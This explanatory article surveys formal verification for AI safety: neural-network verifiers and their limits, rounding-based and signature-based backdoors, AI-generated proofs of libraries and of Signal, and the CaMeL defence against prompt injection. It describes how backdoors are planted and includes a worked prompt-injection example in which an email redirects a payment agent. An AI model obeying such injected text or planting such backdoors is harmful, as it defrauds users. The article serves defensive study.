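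Writing each quantity as a linear formula in the inputs, and substituting numbers only at the end, gives a tighter bound. Neither sum is negative in this range, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2·x2. The x1 terms cancel, so y depends only on x2. Its smallest value is −0.1, at x2 = 0.3, which proves the property.

If a sum can have either sign, the graph of ReLU has a bend in it, and the verifier has to approximate. When z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

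```
ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

If the 0.5 in h2 were 0.6, the sum would run from −0.1 to 0.3, and the line would give h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 + x2 − 0.6) + 0.075. Substituting this into y gives y ≥ 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2 + 0.375, which is never below −0.05. The interval method gives a lower bound of −0.2 for this network, and the true minimum is 0.

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately, a technique called branch and bound. In the original network, even plain intervals succeed once the verifier halves both input ranges:

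| x1 | x2 | Smallest h1 | Largest h2 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Each possible pair of readings lies in one of these boxes, so the property holds for every pair. A good choice of split saves work. Halving x1 alone would have been enough, but halving x2 alone would have left a box with a bound of −0.3.

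Halving the range of each of d inputs gives 2^d boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the number of boxes has 925 digits, and one halving is rarely enough. For images, verifiers therefore split on neurons, treating a negative sum and a non-negative sum as separate cases. In the variant with 0.6, the case where the second sum is not negative gives y = 0.6 − 2·x2 ≥ 0, and the other case gives y = x1 − x2 ≥ 0.1, so two cases are enough to find the exact minimum. But k undecided neurons can still produce 2^k cases.

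No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, one of a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in all cases. It is this hard because small networks can encode logic puzzles. Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. The rule "a or b or not c" fails only when c is 1 and a and b are 0, which is also the only case where ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 instead of 0. Another term, x − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network that adds up such terms for a list of rules outputs zero only when every rule is satisfied. Proving that its output is always above zero therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

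This result is about the worst case. The annual verification contest VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), four tools solved all of them.

### Guarantees without a search

A verifier can skip the search by using a bound on how fast the output can change. In the sensor network, the first layer stretches distances by a factor of √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the final subtraction stretches them by at most √2. Moving the input by a distance r therefore changes y by at most 2r. At the centre of the box y is 0.1, and no point in the box is more than 0.141 from the centre. So y is at least 0.1 − 0.283 = −0.183 throughout the box, which proves the property.

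The limit on the rate of change, here 2, is the Lipschitz constant. In a deep network, the product of the layers' factors is usually far too large to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided this by building an image classifier from operations that never increase distances. They scaled it to between one and two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), and it still comes with exact certificates. They left out attention, the central component of language models, because they knew of no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

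Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size or design, because it never looks at the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the commonest label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the commonest label comes up with probability at least p > ½, then the answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of

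```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the picture moves. Moving the picture moves all its noisy copies with it, so in this case a move of length R lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which reaches one half when R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

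Users have to estimate p by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, users can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius only to 4.3σ. Adding more noise also extends the radius, but makes the picture harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if a developer deploys the bare network to save time.

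### What verifiers achieved in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor (GPU). It answered 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the sets:

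| Task of the network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
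| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much faster. Katz and colleagues developed their method on ACAS Xu, whose networks advise pilots when to turn. One property they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within the time limit.

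The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as the last two rows show. The size of the region and the way the developer trained the network matter at least as much. Some of the regions are tiny. One set of questions is about whether an indoor robot keeps recognising an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Training a network to be easy to certify helps, but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary networks typically label about 95 per cent of the pictures correctly. One network trained for certification labels 83.5 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66 per cent when each colour value may change by 2 steps out of 255. A version trained for changes of 8 steps labels 57.2 per cent correctly, with 35.5 per cent certified.

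The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbots. Some recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list. To specify robustness, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The proofs cover the tiny network but not the language model that produces the lists. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. Many points inside the box probably match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

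A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. The winner had 1, the tool in fourth place had 94, and a tool whose author had introduced a bug just before the deadline had 955. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

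The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for the answer "proved", which stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The people who set these questions had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its answers may be wrong. On another set, the organisers penalised 7 of its 72 answers. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

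### Transformers and frontier models

Current language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input. Bounds on such products are loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x times x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 per cent. *Reluplex* and the transformer both appeared in 2017. Nine years later, the winning verifier left 77 of the 200 questions unresolved, even though each colour value could change by only one step in 255.

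*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its method tries to certify that the model's next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. However, the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no false certificates in 450 checks. Because the choice of factor relies on these tests, the certificates are weaker than proofs.

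The largest openly available language models have around a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Memory is one barrier to verifying models this large, because standard verifiers have to hold the weights and the coefficients of their linear bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods used to train large models to split the weights and coefficients across several processors.

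Even with more memory, developers would still need a property worth proving. Robustness is a suitable property for pictures, because slightly changing a picture's colours doesn't change what it shows. But even the smallest change to a text, replacing one word or symbol with another, can reverse its meaning. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 such units, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten units. A developer of a frontier model would want to prove something like "no text makes the model help with an attack", which covers texts of any length and uses a word, "help", that nobody has defined mathematically.

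### Exact proofs about computers that round

Most verifiers prove facts about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1. In double precision it comes to 1. The result can also depend on the order of the operations, which a GPU may change from one run to the next.

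Rounding can make a proved property fail. Suppose the sensor network adds four million to both h1 and h2 before subtracting one from the other. In exact arithmetic the additions cancel, so the proof that y ≥ −0.2 still holds. But single-precision numbers near four million are 0.25 apart. When the sensors read 0.4 and 0.3, h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0.2, so the sums round to 4,000,000 and 4,000,000.25. The computer gets y = −0.25 and answers "blocked".

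Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did much the same to a real network that classifies handwritten digits. A formally verified program that calculates exactly produced the certificates. Murray's change lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found another image within the certified distance that the network labels differently. In unaltered networks, he found false certificates only at distances of two millionths or less, and none at the distances people normally use.

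A saboteur can do more damage by designing a network to exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that are right 98.11 per cent of the time in one precision and 0.11 per cent of the time in the other. Every verifier they tested missed the problem in at least some of these networks. Rounding is therefore a serious worry for anyone who buys a network from a stranger, though a minor one for someone who trained the network himself.

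Murray also offers a remedy, a certifier that adds a proved limit on the rounding error to the margin it requires. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified. The theory assumes standard rounding. Szász and colleagues know of no sound method for machines that vary the order of operations, and they expect that a sound verifier will need details of the exact hardware and software that will run the network.

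### Using an understanding of the network

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN treat a network as an arbitrary formula. If researchers know how it does its job, a much shorter proof may be enough. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. ("Mechanistic interpretability" means working out what the parts of a trained network do.)

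Suppose a network is given four numbers, each from 0 to 63, and must output the largest. Running it on all 64^4, or 16.8 million, sequences would establish its exact accuracy, and the record of those runs would be a very long proof. If researchers find that the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, they can write a shorter proof. In outline, they check for each pair of numbers that the network attends more to the larger, and for each single number that the network copies it correctly. These checks, about 4,200 in total, establish a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this minimum can also be used to judge the explanation, because a more faithful explanation gives a higher minimum from a shorter proof.

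The weights never match the explanation exactly, so a proof has to assume that every leftover error is in the worst direction, and these assumptions compound from step to step. A hundred errors of 0.1 could add up to 10, although with random signs they would typically come to about 1. Gross and colleagues identify these "structureless" errors as a key obstacle, even in their toy networks.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to directly verify the parts of small models that decide which quotation mark or bracket should come next. At the size of GPT-2, Somani first had to remove a normalisation step and replace attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, with short programs. The rebuilt part for quotation marks needed only three connections. With the original heads, the explanation for brackets was exact only if it included all 144 of them, so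 it did not show which heads mattered. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, gives up the worst-case assumption instead. It uses "heuristic arguments" to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, treating leftover errors as random unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the sensor network, for example, if the two readings are independent standard normal variables, x1 − x2 is normal with variance 2, and a standard formula gives h1 an average of 0.564. The same formula gives 0.349 for h2, so y averages 0.215. This calculation doesn't require running the network, whereas sampling would take about a million runs to get within 0.001.

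In deeper layers the sums are no longer exactly normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore also pass cumulants from layer to layer, which are statistics that measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. This could matter a great deal for safety, because if a model does something disastrous once in a billion cases, a million tests will almost certainly miss it.

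So far the method works on untrained networks with random weights, and it gets worse as the number of layers grows. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulations but not for the requests people type. Wu and colleagues proved that the error is small on average over random weights, but not how large it is for any particular network. Training gives a network structure, so errors that cancel in a random network may add up in a trained one.

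### Theorems about what nobody can prove

Sceptics sometimes argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. One example is the property "never sends more than £100 a day". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then sends £200 if P finishes. The new program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that judged every program correctly could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

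The theorem does not rule out a proof that the £100 guard obeys its limit. It applies only to a procedure that must be right about every program, but a gatekeeper may answer "not proved" and turn away some safe programs. Developers who want approval can then write programs whose safety is easy to prove.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs. The sensor network has at most 2^64 pairs of 32-bit readings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 600 years. The NP-completeness result better describes the obstacle, which is computing time. Rice's theorem does apply to agents that run a network in a loop with unlimited memory, but a developer can still prove properties of a particular agent.

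Deliberately hidden flaws are a more serious problem for buyers. Suppose a bank orders a network that approves loans, and the supplier wants to be able to get any loan approved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how the supplier can add a backdoor to any model by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether some insignificant digits of the application form a valid signature, and if they do, it approves the loan. However many applications the bank tests, it will practically never find a valid signature by chance.

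An inspector who could read the whole model might notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain training methods based on random features, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve.

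The second construction also implies that, for the training methods it covers, no fast verifier can reliably certify the robustness of even honestly trained networks. A network with this backdoor is not robust, because a slight change to almost any input can alter its answer, so a sound verifier will not certify it. A fast verifier that reliably certified honestly trained networks would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

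This doesn't extend to every network. Hu and colleagues train theirs differently and designed it to make certificates easy to obtain. A buyer can insist on such a design and refuse any model without a certificate. The buyer can also choose the random numbers used in training, which are all the supplier needs to control for the construction to work, and repeat the training. If the resulting weights differ from the supplier's, they reveal the tampering, provided that rounding doesn't make honest runs differ too.

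It may also be possible to disarm a backdoor without finding it, which Goldwasser and others studied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear rule f with no constant term. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a user who wants the answer for x can pick r at random, query the model on x + r and r instead, and subtract the second answer from the first. If r is spread widely enough, neither query on its own reveals x, and a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. Few of the tasks that neural networks are used for follow a rule this simple.

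## Proving properties of the software around a model

A company that runs a language model also runs a lot of ordinary software. One program loads the weights into the processors, another receives users' requests, and others pass the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a banking system. Proofs can establish much more about this software than about the network. Programmers wrote each part for a purpose, so somebody can usually explain why it should work, and that explanation is often the outline of a proof. As with the £100 guard, a proof can cover every possible output of the model, however clever or hostile the model is.

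Here are some properties that would address four of the risks people worry about:

| Risk | Property a developer could try to prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | At most 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre over the network | An employee walks out with a disk |
| Tampering | The server loads a model only if its digital fingerprint matches the approved one | The approved model already contains a backdoor |
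| Escape through a software bug | No output of the model makes the surrounding programs write outside their own memory | The processor has a flaw that the proof ignores |
| Unauthorised actions | The agent sends email only to addresses the user has approved | The user approves a fraudster's address |

The first property would slow theft but not prevent it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief who could copy it only over the network would need 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day. The limit also has to allow for customers' traffic. If an answer takes up two kilobytes, 10 gigabytes is enough for five million answers a day. A popular service would need a higher limit, which would let a thief copy the model faster.

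None of these properties prevents harm done through permitted actions. Even when the software works correctly, an agent allowed to email the user's accountant can send false figures, and a chatbot allowed to answer questions can explain how to make a poison.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A program outside an agent's sandbox (the restricted environment the agent works in) may open files that the agent has written. If the program has a memory bug, the agent may be able to write a file that makes the program run instructions the agent chose. Human attackers use the same kind of bug to break into companies and steal data, which could include model weights. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude tried to prove that widely used open-source libraries have no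 such bugs.

The first difficulty is to find a specification for each library without having to study what it is for. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library, and a tool called a fuzzer runs it on millions of generated inputs, looking for one that causes a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continually on open-source software. The people who wrote a fuzz test have already decided which function to call and how, so it takes little work to replace "no crash on the inputs tried" with a statement about all inputs:

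```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    no memory error and no failed assertion
```

(An assertion is a check that programmers put in their code to stop the program if an assumption is false.) The number of inputs this statement covers has more than 150 million digits.

Claude then attempted a proof in Rocq. The theorem is about the compiled program, a list of instructions for a RISC-V processor, rather than the source code. The proof needs a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. But nobody has to trust the compiler, since a compiler mistake would appear in the instructions and make the proof fail.

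An invented example shows how an attempt can expose a bug. A library reads files that begin with a 12-byte header, which includes a 32-bit number n, the length of the text that follows. The library has already checked that the file has at least 12 bytes. It then does this:

```
if n + 12 ≤ size:
    copy n bytes, starting after the header
```

To show that the copy never reads past the end of the file, the prover must derive n + 12 ≤ size. The line above compares n + 12 with size, but it uses 32-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If n is 4,294,967,290, the computer calculates n + 12 as 6, the check succeeds, and the program tries to copy four billion bytes from a short file. The proof fails because the check guarantees only that the wrapped sum is at most the size, which doesn't imply that the true sum is. A length picked at random would trigger the bug about once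 in 358 million attempts, and only if the rest of the file were valid enough for the program to reach the check. Fuzzers do better than random guessing, but they can miss bugs like this.

The fix is to test n ≤ size − 12 instead. The subtraction can't wrap because the file has at least 12 bytes, and adding 12 to both sides gives the fact the prover needed to continue to the next instruction.

A failed proof attempt may mean that the program has a bug, or only that the prover missed an argument. One way to find out is to build an input file from the missing step and run the program on it. Claude found hundreds of real bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past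 the end of the memory set aside for its data.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the property for 239 entry points (the places where a fuzz test calls into a library) in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

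### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Fuzz tests may miss functions that a program calls, and a library that never crashes may still give wrong answers. For some software, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

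That account could have been wrong, and no proof could have shown this, because the official Python interpreter is an ordinary program, not a formal definition. So the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, and around 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. The tests were useful because a sound proof had already ruled out mistakes in the code, so any disagreement had to come from the specification or the trusted base.

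Anthropic's model of the computer is also simplified. It covers only programs with a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), a fixed amount of memory and no dynamic linking (the usual practice of loading shared libraries when a program starts). It does not cover faulty hardware. These are serious restrictions for anyone who wants to protect an AI company, because the software that serves a large model does many things at once on many processors, and some of the worst bugs occur when two threads change the same data. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V.

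The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have begun formally verifying compiled programs for x86, the processor family in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much harder this is than on RISC-V. Linux programs usually rely on glibc, a standard library that chooses highly optimised routines to suit the processor. On the processor the team used, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The simpler library in Anthropic's project does the same job on RISC-V with 14 instructions and four jumps. Leip's team had to reason about the longer routine just to get a program started, because glibc compares text before the program's own code begins.

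Six weeks after starting, they published a proof about one complete program, from launch to exit. The proof assumes the exact processor model of their test machine and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, though it limits what the program may do before then. A customer with a different processor would need a new proof or an argument that the difference doesn't matter.

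Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude failed to prove, and has invited others to check the work. Outside checks are useful because a proof's trusted base, the components it assumes to be correct, can fail. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reported a buffer overflow in the software that a verified program ran on.

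### Twenty person-years for seL4

The usual reference point for how much work verification takes is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, which few companies would consider.

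Anthropic's account has fifteen authors, so even if all of them had worked on nothing else for a month, they would have spent 15 person-months on 123 libraries, plus the cost of computing. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is far more than not crashing, and they spent much of their time working out how to do such a proof at all. The comparison shows that one useful but fairly weak property can now be proved with little human labor, but it doesn't yet show that AI could have saved the seL4 team nineteen of their twenty person-years.

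Claude's proofs are probably also much longer than the seL4 proofs for the same amount of code, since one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the length matters little because a machine checks the proofs.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce just as companies need more of them. AI now writes a large share of new software, and someone has to establish that it works. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and says he would then prefer AI-generated code to handwritten code. That is reasonable where people can state what "correct" means. For the libraries in OSS-Fuzz, the no-crash property was readily available, but a fuller specification would have taken much more thought.

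### The Signal protocol

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of properties that are much harder to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A company that sends model weights between data centres needs similar protection from eavesdroppers.

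A program can be free of crashes and still send every message unencrypted, so the specification has to describe an attacker and what the attacker must not be able to do. One property is authentication, which means that a message comes from the person it appears to come from. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the keys on a phone today still can't read last week's messages. Post-compromise security means that the thief loses the ability to follow the conversation after the theft, because the two phones exchange fresh keys as the conversation continues.

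The researchers used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the right key, and covers every way an attacker could intercept, reorder and replay messages. A computational proof is closer to reality. It assumes that the underlying ciphers are hard to break, and puts a limit on the chance that any attack running in a reasonable time will succeed. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with a future quantum computer, there is only a symbolic proof that they cannot learn the secret two phones agree on at the start of a conversation.

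People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then worked on the proofs without further guidance, and Lean's kernel checked the results. The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on these proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of the ARM processor's instructions.

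In his blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the result "a good thing", and one of his readers asked who was going to read six million lines. A person needs to read only the 26,000 lines, which would fill a book of about 500 pages, but an error there could make the other 6.5 million lines worthless. To help with this, the agents marked roughly 1 per cent of the code for closer human review.

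The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined, but the specifications might have been too weak to catch any. To test them, the researchers reintroduced two bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, into copies of the program. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to find a proof, which could simply mean that the agents had given up too early. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both.

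The proofs cover a small command-line program built on libsignal, which sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. They don't cover key generation, the Signal app or the phone. If a phone generates predictable keys, an attacker can read its messages however well the rest works. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that strong encryption does little for someone whose device is insecure, because a spy who can see the screen doesn't need to break the encryption. The same holds for a model's weights, which may travel safely between data centres but have to be readable by the processors at either end.

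### Where security experts would put the effort

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society took part in interviews and a workshop, and ranked possible work on AI security. They ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, with the example of a provable mechanism to stop an AI system from sending out data without authorisation. Three related protections ranked higher: detailed permissions for AI agents (third), hardware that keeps weights and data secure during use (fourth), and a tamper-proof module for storing weights (eighth).

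None of the four was among the six most cost-effective priorities, which were led by a library of security resources and standards for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is unsurprising because formal verification was expensive for decades, but it should rank higher if the results on OSS-Fuzz and Signal hold up elsewhere. Some of the authors also have a stake in the recommendations. One co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on permissions and verification could expand the company's market. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check for such influence.

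Agent permissions probably ranked so high because agents already have access to people's email and money. Proofs like the ones Claude wrote for libraries don't help much here, since an agent can do damage with software that works perfectly.

### Controlling what an agent does with what it reads

Suppose a user tells her payment agent to pay the plumber's latest bill, which came by email. A fraudster has sent an email in the plumber's name that ends with an instruction to send £90 to another account. This attack is called a prompt injection. An ordinary agent reads the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may obey both. The £100 guard won't stop the £90 payment, because it is within the limit.

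Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL that keeps requests and untrusted text apart. One language model, the planner, sees the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program, which in this case might be:

```
email  := latest_email(from = "plumber")
amount := ask_reader(email, "What is the total due?")
pay(to = address_book["plumber"], amount)
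```

A second language model, the reader, sees the email but has no access to tools and can only fill in the amount. Whatever the fraudster writes, the program makes one payment, to the account in the user's address book. The fraudster can still change the size of the payment, so the £100 guard remains useful.

If the plumber's account number isn't in the address book, the program has to take it from the email as well, and the fraudster can then supply his own. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it. Anything the program computes from the email carries the email's label. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "pay only accounts the user has supplied". If the action would break the policy, the interpreter stops and can ask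 the user what to do.

The guarantee is that every action comes from a program based on the user's request, and that the data used in the action satisfies the policy. It doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. This is a great advantage over training an agent to ignore suspicious instructions, because an attacker can keep rewording an email until it deceives a model, but can't change the email's label that way. The guarantee does depend on sensible policies and on the interpreter, which Debenedetti and colleagues did not formally verify. Information can also leak in ways the labels don't track. For example, if a program fetches one web page for each unpaid bill, the website's owner can count the bills.

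This kind of safety makes a system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for a system with no defence. CaMeL has trouble when the right plan depends on untrusted text. If the user says "do everything on the list my boss sent me", the planner can't see the list, and a system that used the list to determine the program would be open to attack again. Policies that are too strict are also dangerous, because a user who has to approve forty actions a day will soon approve them without reading them.

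CaMeL also doesn't prevent text from misleading the user without triggering an action. If she asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a hidden instruction in one review can make the model reading them praise a filthy hotel. The summary goes only to her, as she asked, so it breaks no policy, and she may then book the room herself. The design doesn't protect other people from the user either, because it treats her requests as trustworthy. If she asks the agent to send a neighbour threatening messages, and the planner doesn't refuse, every message will comply with the policy.

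## Checking a machine-checked proof

Suppose the company that sells the £100 payment guard sends a bank a Lean file and tells the bank that it proves the limit. The bank's engineer did not write the proof and will probably never read it, but she can still find out what it establishes. Her procedure has seven steps:

1. Rebuild the proof from source, using the stated versions of Lean, its libraries and the guard.
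2. List the axioms and unproved placeholders on which the theorem depends.
3. Run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote independently.
4. Confirm, with a tool such as Lean's comparator, that the file proves the theorem the company advertised.
5. Read every definition and hypothesis in the theorem.
6. Look for a vacuous statement, meaning one that would be true whatever the guard did.
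7. Test the running system, especially the parts outside the proof.

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The official guidance, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

### Placeholders and axioms

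When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows a blue double check mark beside it, but the mark doesn't guarantee that everything the theorem relies on has been proved. A programmer can postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean then treats the missing part as true. The theorem with the gap gets no check mark, but a second theorem that relies on it does.

The command #print axioms exposes such gaps by listing everything a theorem assumes without proof, directly or through other theorems. A finished proof normally needs at most Lean's three standard axioms. The entry "sorryAx" means that something is unfinished, and any other name is an assumption somebody added. If an added assumption is false, it may allow a proof of anything. Rute (2025), advising outsiders on the Lean community's forum, wrote that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

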